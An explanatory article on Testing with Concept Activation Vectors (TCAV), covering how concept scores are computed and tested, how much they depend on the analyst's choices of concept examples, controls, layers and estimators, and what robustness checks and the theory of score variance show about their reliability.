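# Robustness checks on concept-based explanations: what stability across concept examples, controls and layers shows

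## How a concept-based explanation is made and which choices it depends on

A concept-based explanation is a claim that a neural network's output depends on something a person can name, for example that stripes raise an image classifier's score for "zebra", or that a model grading eye scans responds to laser scars. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models' behaviour understandable to people. Most of them explain an already trained network without changing it. Much of the work in the area builds on Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as an alternative to pixel-based explanations.

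A saliency map highlights the parts of one picture to which the network's output is most sensitive. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the viewer still has to guess whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered, and has to look at many pictures before concluding anything about zebras in general. TCAV gives one number for a whole class of inputs and a concept the analyst chooses, which need not be among the network's training labels.

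This suits auditors, meaning anyone who has to judge a model, often one they did not build. A classifier can reach high accuracy through spurious correlations, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, and accuracy figures alone will not expose them. Auditors also tend to express their suspicions in words rather than pixels. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks and found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the labels. They also examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade, and the model often predicted grade 2 for grade 1 images. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less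 weight for grade 1. People may retrain or reject a model on such evidence, so it matters whether a second analyst using different pictures and settings would have found the same thing.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class, called a logit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

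Choosing a layer splits the network in two. The part up to that layer, *f*, takes an input x and returns a list of activations, *f*(x). The rest of the network, *h*, takes those activations and returns the score for one class, such as zebra. The activations for one photograph are a point in a space with one dimension for each number the layer outputs. For example, if a layer outputs a 14-by-14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, flattening the grid into one list gives a point with 100,352 coordinates.

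The gradient of *h* at that point is another list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the zebra score changes when one activation increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Because *h* is usually non-linear, the gradient differs between inputs, so increasing the same activation may raise the zebra score for one photograph and lower it for another.

### From two sets of examples to one score

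The analyst first collects a concept set of examples that show the concept and a control set for contrast. Captum, an open-source library of explanation tools, provides a worked example, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*. Its concept set is 120 photographs of striped textures, and its control set is 120 random photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

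The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations there. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the control points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the concept side. Here, *v* denotes the CAV scaled to length 1.

Next come the inputs whose classification needs explaining, here 50 photographs of zebras. For each one the analyst computes the concept sensitivity, which is how fast the class score rises when the activations move a small distance ε along the CAV:

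S(x) = lim (ε→0) [*h*(*f*(x) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(x))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(x)) · *v*

The expression on the right is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A positive value means that shifting this photograph's activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise its zebra score.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive:

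TCAV score = (number of inputs x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

A score near 1 means the concept direction favours the class for almost all photographs, a score near 0 means it disfavours the class for almost all of them, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. In Captum's example, the striped CAVs scored between 0.98 and 1 for zebras at all three layers, so the sensitivity was positive for at least 98% of the photographs at each layer.

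To see how the count behaves, suppose the layer has only two activations and the class has four inputs. An analyst fits a CAV, (0.6, 0.8), and a colleague using a different control set gets (0.8, 0.6). The two directions are about 16 degrees apart.

| Gradient of the input | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
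| (−1, 0.5) | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

The network is unchanged and neither CAV is a mistake, yet one analyst would report that the concept favours the class and the other would report no consistent effect. The scores differ only because the sensitivity of the input with gradient (−1, 1) crossed zero. The sensitivity of the input below it in the table also fell, from −0.2 to −0.5, but this didn't affect the score because its sign stayed the same. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes the size of the sensitivities into account, and Captum reports one next to the sign count. The sign count remains the usual choice, presumably because a percentage is easy to read. The discrepancy in the table is realistic, as Wenkmann and Garreau warn that practitioners may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

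### Repetition, random CAVs and the t-test

A linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of examples, including two sets of random photographs. With 240 examples in a space of 100,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets, whatever the pictures show. A single CAV with a high score is therefore weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to repeat the analysis, typically 500 times, with the same concept set and a new batch of random controls each time. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores across the runs. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, and make the significance threshold twice as strict (a Bonferroni correction) because they test more than one hypothesis. In their zebra experiment, this procedure removed some CAVs for "dotted" that had scored high at one layer of the network, although dots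 are an implausible reason to classify an image as a zebra.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, replace the fixed 0.5 with an empirical baseline. They train random CAVs, each on a pair of random sets, and compute a TCAV score for each CAV. The mean of those scores at a given layer and class is the null score, and a concept's scores count as high or low relative to it. The null score is often very close to 0.5, which is expected because the two sets in a random pair are interchangeable, and swapping them reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3.

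The test then compares two groups of scores. With *m* for a group's mean, *s* for its standard deviation and *n* for the number of scores in it, the statistic is

t = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Suppose 30 concept CAVs have a mean score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 30 random CAVs have a mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The denominator of t is then about 0.041, and t is about 7.3. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the two true means were equal, and here it is tiny. The test is two-sided because a concept may count against a class as well as for it. Welch's t-test, the version used here, allows for different spreads in the two groups, which is sensible when scores from random directions vary more than scores from a real concept. Nicolson and colleagues accept a concept when p is below 0.01. A p-value below this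 threshold is evidence that the two averages differ, but it can't establish that the CAV captures the concept it is named after.

Software does not always run the comparison that its description suggests. Captum's example is meant to compare striped scores with random ones. But when a classifier separates only two sets, the vector for the random set is the striped CAV reversed, so its score is one minus the striped score (0.02 when the striped score is 0.98, for example). The code compares the striped scores from four classifiers with the reversed vectors' scores from the same four classifiers. The two means differ exactly when the striped mean differs from 0.5, so this is in effect a test against 0.5 that does not involve random CAVs. (The example uses pairs of random sets in a separate test.) The code calls a function from the statistics library SciPy that is meant for two independent samples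 and assumes equal variances by default. These samples are not independent, because each striped score determines the other score, and treating them as independent overstates the evidence. An auditor who reads that a concept was "significant against random" should ask which of these comparisons the analyst ran.

### Being readable and being used

The procedure produces two numbers that are easy to confuse, CAV accuracy and the TCAV score. CAV accuracy is the share of examples that the linear classifier classifies correctly, and it helps assess whether the concept can be read from the layer. The TCAV score helps assess whether the class score depends on the direction the classifier found.

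A concept can be perfectly readable at a layer without affecting the output. For example, a layer might have two activations, with the class score depending only on the first, so that every input has the gradient (1, 0), and striped and unstriped examples differing only in the second. The classifier separates the examples perfectly and returns the CAV (0, 1). Its dot product with every gradient is 0, so stripes don't affect the class score. If a little sampling noise tilts the CAV to roughly (0.01, 1), every sensitivity becomes about 0.01. Because all the sensitivities are now positive, the TCAV score rises to 1. A high TCAV score therefore indicates that the sensitivity is consistent in direction, but its size may still be negligible.

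If the classifier does no better than guessing on new examples, its boundary reflects chance features of the sample, but the procedure still produces a score. Analysts therefore measure CAV accuracy on examples held back from the fitting, and some discard CAVs that fall below a threshold. Nicolson and colleagues keep only CAVs with at least 90% accuracy in their experiments on synthetic images and ImageNet. Kim and colleagues also used accuracy to estimate where in a network a concept becomes readable. Colours were easy to classify at every layer they examined, while accuracy for more abstract concepts such as objects rose towards the output.

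### The choices that enter

Five decisions by the analyst go into every TCAV score.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Settings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Concept set | Which examples stand for the concept | 30 pictures per concept from a web search (Kim and colleagues); 120 texture photographs (Captum) |
| Control set | What the concept contrasts with | Random inputs; inputs without the concept; examples of rival concepts |
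| Layer | Where to split the network | Three layers of one network (Captum); layers near the output (Nicolson and colleagues) |
| Estimator | How to compute the CAV | Linear support vector machine; logistic regression; difference of means |
| Repetitions | How many control sets to draw | Typically 500 (Kim and colleagues); 30 (Nicolson and colleagues); 4 (Captum) |

A CAV points from the control examples toward the concept examples, so it depends on both sets. If the striped examples are close-ups of fabric and the controls are ordinary scenes, the direction may represent close-ups of flat surfaces as well as stripes. Kim and colleagues use this dependence deliberately in relative CAVs, where the controls for "striped" are dotted and meshed textures. The resulting score measures only whether stripes matter more than other patterns, and many of the results in their paper are relative in this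 way. Two analysts who both report a score of 0.9 for stripes may have measured different things if they used different controls.

The choice of layer depends partly on computing power, since an analyst may not have enough to test every layer of a large network. Nicolson and colleagues favour layers near the output, where CAV accuracy tends to be higher and the activations probably contain less information that is irrelevant to the prediction. However, they exclude layers that no non-linear function follows. For such a layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every input. All the sensitivities for a given CAV are then equal, and its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Scores can still differ between the remaining layers.

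A linear support vector machine and logistic regression both estimate the CAV by searching for a separating boundary, but they use different criteria. The difference of means requires no search. It subtracts the control set's average activations from the concept set's and uses the result as the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau report that these procedures produce very similar directions. *FastCAV* (2025) also reports similar TCAV explanations when its faster estimator replaces the support vector machine. On the evidence so far, the choice of estimator looks the least worrying of the five.

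Summaries seldom mention some of the smaller choices. Captum's example replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which accumulate the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. Its significance threshold is p < 0.05, while Nicolson and colleagues use 0.01. Someone also has to choose which zebra images represent the zebra class.

### Related methods with the same dependence

These choices remain when the analyst uses another concept-based method. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object to the flat boundary because a network that tells tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart has to keep the four classes separable, but training does not force the striped animals onto one side of a plane and the unstriped ones onto the other. If the four groups sat at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, no straight line could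 separate striped from unstriped. They therefore fit a curved boundary and represent the concept as a region of the activation space, which may consist of several separate clusters. Their counterpart to the TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. The analyst still picks positive examples, negative examples and a layer, and now also a kernel, the function that defines how close two activation lists are. The score uses no gradient. It measures how much a class overlaps with a concept at that layer, which seems closer to measuring what can be read from the activations than what the output depends on.

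Automatic concept discovery aims to avoid hand-picked examples. The method in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), known as ACE, cuts the images of a class into segments, groups segments with similar activations into clusters, and treats each cluster as a concept set. It then ranks the clusters by TCAV score. This reduces the analyst's role in choosing the concept sets but doesn't remove it, because the clusters depend on settings. In *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that includes ACE, the defaults are 50 images per class, segmentation at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image), one particular layer for the activations and 10 clusters, and the user can change any of them. The scoring step also needs controls. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) applied ACE to networks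 that diagnose plant diseases, and obtained the CAV for each cluster by training a support vector machine to distinguish the cluster's patches from random counterexamples at a chosen layer.

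## What a robustness check is and what agreement can show

A robustness check repeats an analysis with one or more defensible choices changed, to see whether the conclusion holds. For a TCAV analysis, this could mean collecting new pictures of stripes, drawing new controls or using another layer. Such checks are routine in applied economics. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, found that 52 of the 56 papers one journal published in 2023 explicitly report them. Researchers often conclude that their results are "qualitatively similar" across the checks, without measuring the similarity.

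Researchers who find the same result under every choice they tried may infer that no single choice produced it, and then that it is true. The first inference is fairly safe. Most of the dispute is about the second, because an error common to all the analyses would also make them agree.

### Agreement among independent methods

The biologist Richard Levins gave the argument its best-known form. Every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so a modeller can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result that follows from all the models a robust theorem.

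Levins's example is the claim that species evolve to live in a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. One model has two distinct environments and gives every type of organism a fitness curve of the same shape, with the peak in a different place. Another allows a continuous range of environments and fixes only the area under the curve. Both models are used to find the best possible population and leave out genetics, so Levins added a third that includes one gene with two variants. All three support the claim. Dropping something that the first two models had in common matters more than the number of models.

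The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a procedure with four steps: study the same thing through several independent processes, look for results that stay the same across them, establish the range over which they stay the same, and explain any failures. Suppose each of *m* ways of reaching a result fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent. All of them fail with probability

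*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*m*

If a conclusion can be reached in three independent ways, each with a 0.1 chance of failure, the probability that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001. If an argument instead needs three independent steps to succeed, each with the same chance of failure, it holds with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The formula assumes that the three ways fail independently. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 0.1 chance of being false, and they would all fail if it were false, the probability that they all fail is at least 0.1. Adding more ways that rely on the same assumption can't bring it below 0.1. Wimsatt calls agreement between methods that only seem independent "illusory robustness".

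### When the methods share an error

Levins gives an example of agreement that misleads. The standard equation for population growth is d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*, where *x* is the population, *r* its intrinsic growth rate and *K* the number the environment can support. One can derive from it that a higher *r* leads to a smaller average population. A quite different model of many predator and prey species gives the same result. According to Levins, both results arise because a high *r* in these equations also speeds up the crash when the population exceeds its limit. Nobody intended this effect when they defined *r*, and it may not hold in nature. Adding a term −*px* for deaths from outside predators can reverse the conclusion, because the population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which increases with *r*.

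Wimsatt's main case is the long debate among biologists over whether natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Almost all of 12 published mathematical models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade returned to the models and found five widely shared assumptions. Each model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. All five were unrealistic, and each on its own worked strongly against group selection. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although reproductive rate has a far greater effect on selection. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against the idea doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt attributes it to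 habits of simplification that they all shared, such as thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. Another dozen models built in the same way would have agreed too. Wade's experiments revealed the error because they didn't depend on the shared assumptions.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, made this worry a general objection. If a modeller knows that one of several models is true, but not which one, anything that follows from all of them must be true. But Levins's models are all false in some respect, and their agreement may reflect only what they have in common. Weisberg replies in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that the practice supports a conditional claim that if the structure common to the models is present in the world, the result will follow, other things equal. Showing that the structure is present requires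 separate evidence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* adds that if a result survives the removal of one false assumption, this shows only that the result doesn't depend on that assumption. It could still come from a false component that all the models contain.

I find Weisberg's conditional version the most useful for audits.

Applied to TCAV, it implies that if a single direction in the activations can represent stripes, and if the pictures have only stripes in common, then a stable high score means that the network responds to stripes. Changing the pictures or the layer does not test the first condition, which Crabbé and van der Schaar dispute.

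Philosophers still disagree about how much of Levins's argument holds up. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) report that some accept robustness as evidence under strict conditions, while others hold that any robustness will prove illusory on closer inspection. They also note that a fragile result can be at least as valuable as a robust one. For example, a score that drops sharply when outdoor scenes replace random controls gives an auditor a clue about what the CAV had picked up.

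### When a check is a real test

Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that people use "robustness" for several different things, and that a justification for one doesn't automatically carry over to another. Two of his varieties are inferential robustness, where the analyst varies the assumptions used to draw a conclusion from fixed data, and measurement robustness, where different procedures measure the same quantity. Rerunning TCAV with other settings is closer to the inferential kind, since the network, the zebra photographs and most of the procedure stay the same. Comparing TCAV with an experiment that edits the stripes out of the photographs would be closer to the measurement kind, where the independence of the procedures is easier to defend.

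Econometricians have asked more precisely when a robustness check can count as a test. An economist who wants to know how much job training raises wages might fit a regression, which estimates how wages vary with training while holding other recorded variables constant. The economist might then add or remove some of those variables to see whether the training coefficient changes. In *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, Lu and White (2014) conclude that such checks, as researchers commonly run them, are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the coefficient has its intended causal meaning.

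Passing robustness checks isn't sufficient for an estimate to be right. If motivated people are more likely to take training and also earn more, and no dataset records motivation, every version of the regression will overstate the effect of training on earnings. Passing isn't necessary either, because some added variables move the coefficient even when the original set was adequate, as Chen and Pearl (2015) point out. If training raises wages by getting people into better occupations, adding occupation to the regression will shrink the coefficient, although the original estimate of the total effect was right.

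Lu and White's remedy is to decide which coefficients should stay the same if the causal interpretation is correct, choose the comparison variables accordingly, and test whether those coefficients differ by more than sampling error allows. Prallon observes that this test requires every specification to identify exactly the same quantity, which is often too strict. Her alternative is a "robustness radius". With θ₀ for the main result and θ₁, …, θₘ for the checks, it is the smallest distance *b* at which the data do not reject the hypothesis

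max |θ₀ − θⱼ| ≤ *b*

In words, every check lies within *b* of the main result. The method accounts for how noisy the estimates are and how strongly they correlate. But the radius is a lower confidence limit on the largest difference, so very noisy checks can produce a radius of zero. A small radius is therefore weak evidence of agreement unless the estimates are precise.

*Robustness?* (2026), a discussion paper on comparing estimates across specifications, uses a minimum equivalence bound, the smallest tolerance within which an analyst can judge the estimates equivalent. In some of the prominent economics papers it re-examines, the estimates appear to agree because they are imprecise rather than stable. The same can happen with TCAV. If one control set gives a mean score of 0.9 and another gives 0.6 with a very wide spread, the difference may not be statistically significant, but that does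 not show that the two agree.

### Running all the defensible analyses

A researcher who picks a handful of checks can, deliberately or not, pick those that agree. Steegen et al. (2016) instead propose a multiverse analysis, which runs the analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. It aims to show in detail how robust or fragile the results are and to identify the choices they depend on.

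Steegen et al. use two published psychology studies on whether fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes. In the first study, the original analysis found that the effect of fertility on religiosity depended on relationship status (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed five ways of defining high- and low-fertility days, two ways of estimating the next menstrual period, three ways of classifying relationships, three rules for excluding women by cycle length and two for excluding those unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. After they removed 60 inconsistent ones, only 7 of the remaining 120 datasets gave a significant result. If there were no effect, about 6 would be expected at the 0.05 threshold.

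Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a related tool, the specification curve. The analyst runs all the reasonable and non-redundant specifications, plots the estimates from smallest to largest, and marks below each one which choices produced it. If all the low estimates share one exclusion rule, the plot shows it. The analyst then tests the curve as a whole by shuffling the data so that no real effect remains, rerunning every specification, and checking how often the shuffled data produce a curve as extreme as the real one. Because every rerun uses the same overlapping specifications, the comparison accounts for the dependence between them.

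Neither method specifies which alternatives are reasonable. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, note that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) sort choices by what the analyst knows about them. Alternatives are equivalent if they are interchangeable ways of answering the same question, and non-equivalent if one is a better measure or if they estimate different effects. A third group covers cases where the analyst doesn't know whether the alternatives are equivalent. Filling a multiverse with non-equivalent alternatives can hide a real effect among poor analyses, or average the answers to different questions.

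For concept-based explanations, this distinction looks as follows.

| What changes | Kind of choice | What disagreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Which random photographs serve as controls | Equivalent | Sampling noise, so use more pictures or more draws |
| Random photographs or dotted textures as controls | Non-equivalent | The score depends on what the concept is contrasted with |
| Which 50 pictures come from the same search for stripes | Equivalent | Sampling noise, or a search that returns a mixture of things |
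| Striped fabrics or striped animals as the concept set | Uncertain | The network may not treat them as one concept |
| Which layer is read | Non-equivalent or uncertain | The concept may play a different part at different depths |

### Setting up a grid in advance

Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. Three people each collect a concept set of striped things. The auditor uses three kinds of controls (random photographs, unstriped textures and outdoor scenes without stripes) and tests four layers. This gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 analyses, or cells. Redrawing control pictures of the same kind is an equivalent choice, so it counts as repetition within a cell. With 30 draws per cell, the auditor fits 1,080 CAVs and gets a mean score and a spread for each cell.

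The auditor should write down the cells and the rule for agreement before seeing any scores. The rule could be that every cell's mean score must exceed its null score by at least 0.15, with p below 0.01. The plan also has to cover cells where the classifier can't separate the two sets on new examples. These cells have no usable CAV, so the auditor should report them as missing rather than count them for or against the claim. The auditor may also need to exclude some combinations from the start, as in the multiverse of Steegen et al. One example is a layer with no non-linear function after it, where the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

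The report should include all 36 scores with their null scores, spreads and CAV accuracies, along with the typical size of the sensitivities. A single percentage doesn't show where the disagreements are. If 27 cells agree and 9 don't, those 9 could be scattered over the grid, which suggests noise, or they could be all the cells of one layer, which suggests that the concept has no consistent effect there. Because changing the control or the layer may change the question being tested, it makes sense to read the grid as 12 questions (3 kinds of control at 4 layers), each tested with three concept sets.

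Even if all 36 cells agree, they aren't 36 independent confirmations. They share the network, the zebra photographs and the estimator. Each concept set appears in 12 cells, each kind of control in 12 and each layer in 9. If the scores in *n* cells are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent scores. For 36 cells and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2. The formula concerns only random variation, and an error common to all the cells would remain even if the correlation were zero.

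A version of the specification-curve test can handle the dependence. The auditor pools the pictures, randomly splits them into mock concept and control sets, and reruns the whole grid, repeating this process, say, 99 times. If the real grid's median score is higher than the median in every rerun, the one-sided p-value is 0.01. This is good evidence that some systematic difference between the striped pictures and the controls raises the zebra score, but that difference may be something other than stripes.

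### Reliability, validity and what agreement changes

Psychologists distinguish between a measurement's reliability, which is whether repeating it gives the same result, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A stable TCAV score is reliable but may not be valid. For example, if the network responds to high-contrast edges and all three concept sets for "striped" contain more of them than the controls do, the CAVs will score high throughout the grid because of the edges, not the stripes.

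Wimsatt draws on a paper by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who asked for two kinds of evidence. Different methods of measuring one trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should not agree merely because they are insensitive to the trait (discriminant validity). A grid of agreeing scores for stripes provides only a weak form of the first, since every cell uses the same basic method. The auditor can look for the second by running the same grid on other concepts, such as dots or high-contrast pictures without stripes. If these concepts score just as high in every cell, the result for stripes is little evidence of anything specific to stripes.

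A calculation with invented numbers shows how far agreement should shift an auditor's beliefs. There are three possibilities: the network uses stripes, it uses a correlated concept such as high-contrast edges instead, or it uses neither and any high score is due to chance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of full agreement if it were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three.

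| Possibility | Prior | Chance of full agreement | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| A correlated concept instead | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

Agreement nearly rules out chance, whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03. It barely changes the odds of stripes against the correlated concept, which rise from 2.5 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1, because both would produce agreement about equally often. The probability of the correlated concept rises from 0.20 to 0.25 because some of the probability lost by chance shifts to it.

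Treating the 36 cells as independent would overstate the evidence for stripes. Full agreement across the cells favours stripes over the correlated concept by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. An auditor who applied that factor once for each cell would multiply the odds by about 122 and end up at roughly 306 to 1 instead of about 2.9 to 1.

To separate the two explanations, the auditor needs a check whose likely result differs between them. Suppose the auditor uses controls that match the striped pictures in contrast, and that a high score then has probability 0.8 if the network uses stripes, 0.2 if it uses contrast and 0.05 if it uses neither. Suppose also that these probabilities, which are invented too, are the same whether or not the earlier checks agreed. A high score would then raise the probability that the network uses stripes from 0.72 to about 0.92 and lower the probability that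 it uses contrast from 0.25 to about 0.08.

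## Mathematical results: how much scores vary by chance

An auditor who redraws the control pictures within one cell of such a grid gets a somewhat different score each time. The spread of these scores determines how many draws are enough and how much two cells' scores must differ before the gap needs an explanation. Kim and colleagues advised averaging over repeated runs but gave no theory of how many runs are needed or how many controls each run should contain. Wenkmann and Garreau developed such a theory, and a second group has since disputed part of their advice.

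### How the direction settles

Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept set fixed, draw N controls at random from the training data, and study how the CAV changes as N grows. This matches ordinary practice, because labelled examples of a concept are scarce and random inputs are easy to get. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples.

The difference of means is the simplest case, because only the control set's average changes between runs. An average of N independent draws has 1/N of the variance of a single draw, so

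Var(CAV) = (variance of one control's activations) / N

where "variance" is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The formula is exact for every N. Ten times as many controls cut the variance to a tenth, and the typical distance between a CAV and its long-run average to about a third. Halving that distance takes four times as many controls.

Logistic regression has no formula this simple. It models the probability that a list of activations *a* came from the concept set as

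P(concept | *a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β · *a*)))

and picks the α and β that best fit the two sets, with a penalty on large values of β. The fitted β is the CAV. The main theorem describes its behaviour as N grows:

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

Here β_N is the CAV from N controls, β_∞ is a fixed limit, and Σ is a fixed matrix of variances and covariances. For large N, the CAV roughly follows a bell curve around its limit, with variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the same rate for the support vector machine and for the curved concept regions of Crabbé and van der Schaar.

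The theorem rests on four assumptions. The controls must surround the concept set's average, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction. The classifier's baseline odds of "concept" must shrink in proportion to 1/N as controls come to outnumber concept examples. Extreme activations must be rare, which holds whenever activations are bounded. The CAV must also converge to some fixed limit, an assumption Wenkmann and Garreau call central. Because the theorem assumes convergence, it gives the speed at which the CAV converges but doesn't prove that it does. It also doesn't prove that the limit is the right direction.

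The theorem also holds the number of coordinates fixed while N goes to infinity, but a layer may have 100,000 coordinates and an analyst may use 100 controls. For logistic regression, experiments are therefore needed to check whether the same pattern appears in practice.

Concept sensitivity inherits the 1/N rate, because a given photograph's gradient doesn't change between runs.

### Why the score can keep fluctuating

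The link does not hold for the TCAV score because the score only counts signs. When an input's sensitivity is close to zero, a slight change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity, as in the earlier example with two CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points.

Suppose a class has 100 inputs. Sixty always have positive sensitivity, 20 always have negative sensitivity, and the other 20 are borderline and flip together, positive in half of the runs and negative in the rest. The TCAV score is then 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is 0.1, whatever N is.

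The example depends on the 20 inputs changing sign together. If they changed sign independently, the changes would largely cancel and the standard deviation would be only about 0.02. But all the inputs share one CAV, so when its direction shifts, inputs with similar gradients change sign at the same time. For the same reason, testing more zebra photographs doesn't reduce the variation much.

Averaging a score over *k* independent runs reduces its variance from *s*² to *s*²/*k*. With 25 runs, the standard deviation in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.1/√25 = 0.02.

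Wenkmann and Garreau's intuition is that borderline points explain a pattern they saw in data. Strictly, the fluctuation lasts forever only for an input whose sensitivity to the limiting CAV is exactly zero. An input with sensitivity close to zero eventually settles, but this may take more controls than anyone uses. Suppose an input's limiting sensitivity is 0.05 and the random error is normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√N. Its estimated sensitivity then has the wrong sign in 39% of runs at N = 30, 19% at N = 300 and 0.3% at N = 3,000.

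### What the experiments found

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, each from a fresh sample of controls, measured how much the 50 varied, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They used four kinds of data:

| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ResNet-50 and other image classifiers | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Tables | A small network that predicts whether income exceeds $50,000 | Male, female |
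| Text | A BERT sentiment classifier; SmolLM2, a small language model | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | CLIP and LLaVA, which process both | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |

They report that the variance of the CAV falls approximately as 1/N for every kind of data, model and estimator, but the curves they fitted to the results are less uniform than this suggests. Each curve has the form *a*/N + *b*, where *b* is variance that adding more controls would not remove. The theory predicts that *b* is zero. The table gives the curves for the earlier of two ResNet-50 layers and the variances they imply at either end of the range of N.

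| Estimator | Fitted variance of the CAV | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

A pure 1/N law would cut the variance by a factor of 30 over this range, but the fitted curves give factors of about 21, 7 and 1.6. Wenkmann and Garreau expect some settings to converge slowly, since their theorem describes a limit. But the support vector machine is the default in the original TCAV software, and on these figures an analyst who uses it gains little from adding controls. The estimators therefore differ in how noisy they are, even though they give similar directions on average.

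Computing time grows in proportion to N for all three estimators, but with the square of N for curved concept regions. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which computing the difference of means was about 46 times faster than fitting a classifier. In their tests on tabular data, the difference of means varied least for any given computing time.

Other settings mattered less. On the tabular data, a stronger penalty in the logistic regression reduced the variance, and rescaling the activations also changed it, but neither altered the downward trend. The random starting point of the fit made almost no difference. The constants also depend on the layer, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating N for each new network, layer or implementation.

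In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant, or fell at first and then levelled off, while the CAV kept getting steadier. The level where it settled varied a great deal. With logistic regression, the fitted floor for the earlier ResNet-50 layer corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04. For one layer of the BERT classifier, it corresponds to about 0.15. At that level, chance alone would typically make two runs differ by about 0.2, for example by giving scores of 0.7 and 0.5.

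### How to spend a fixed number of controls

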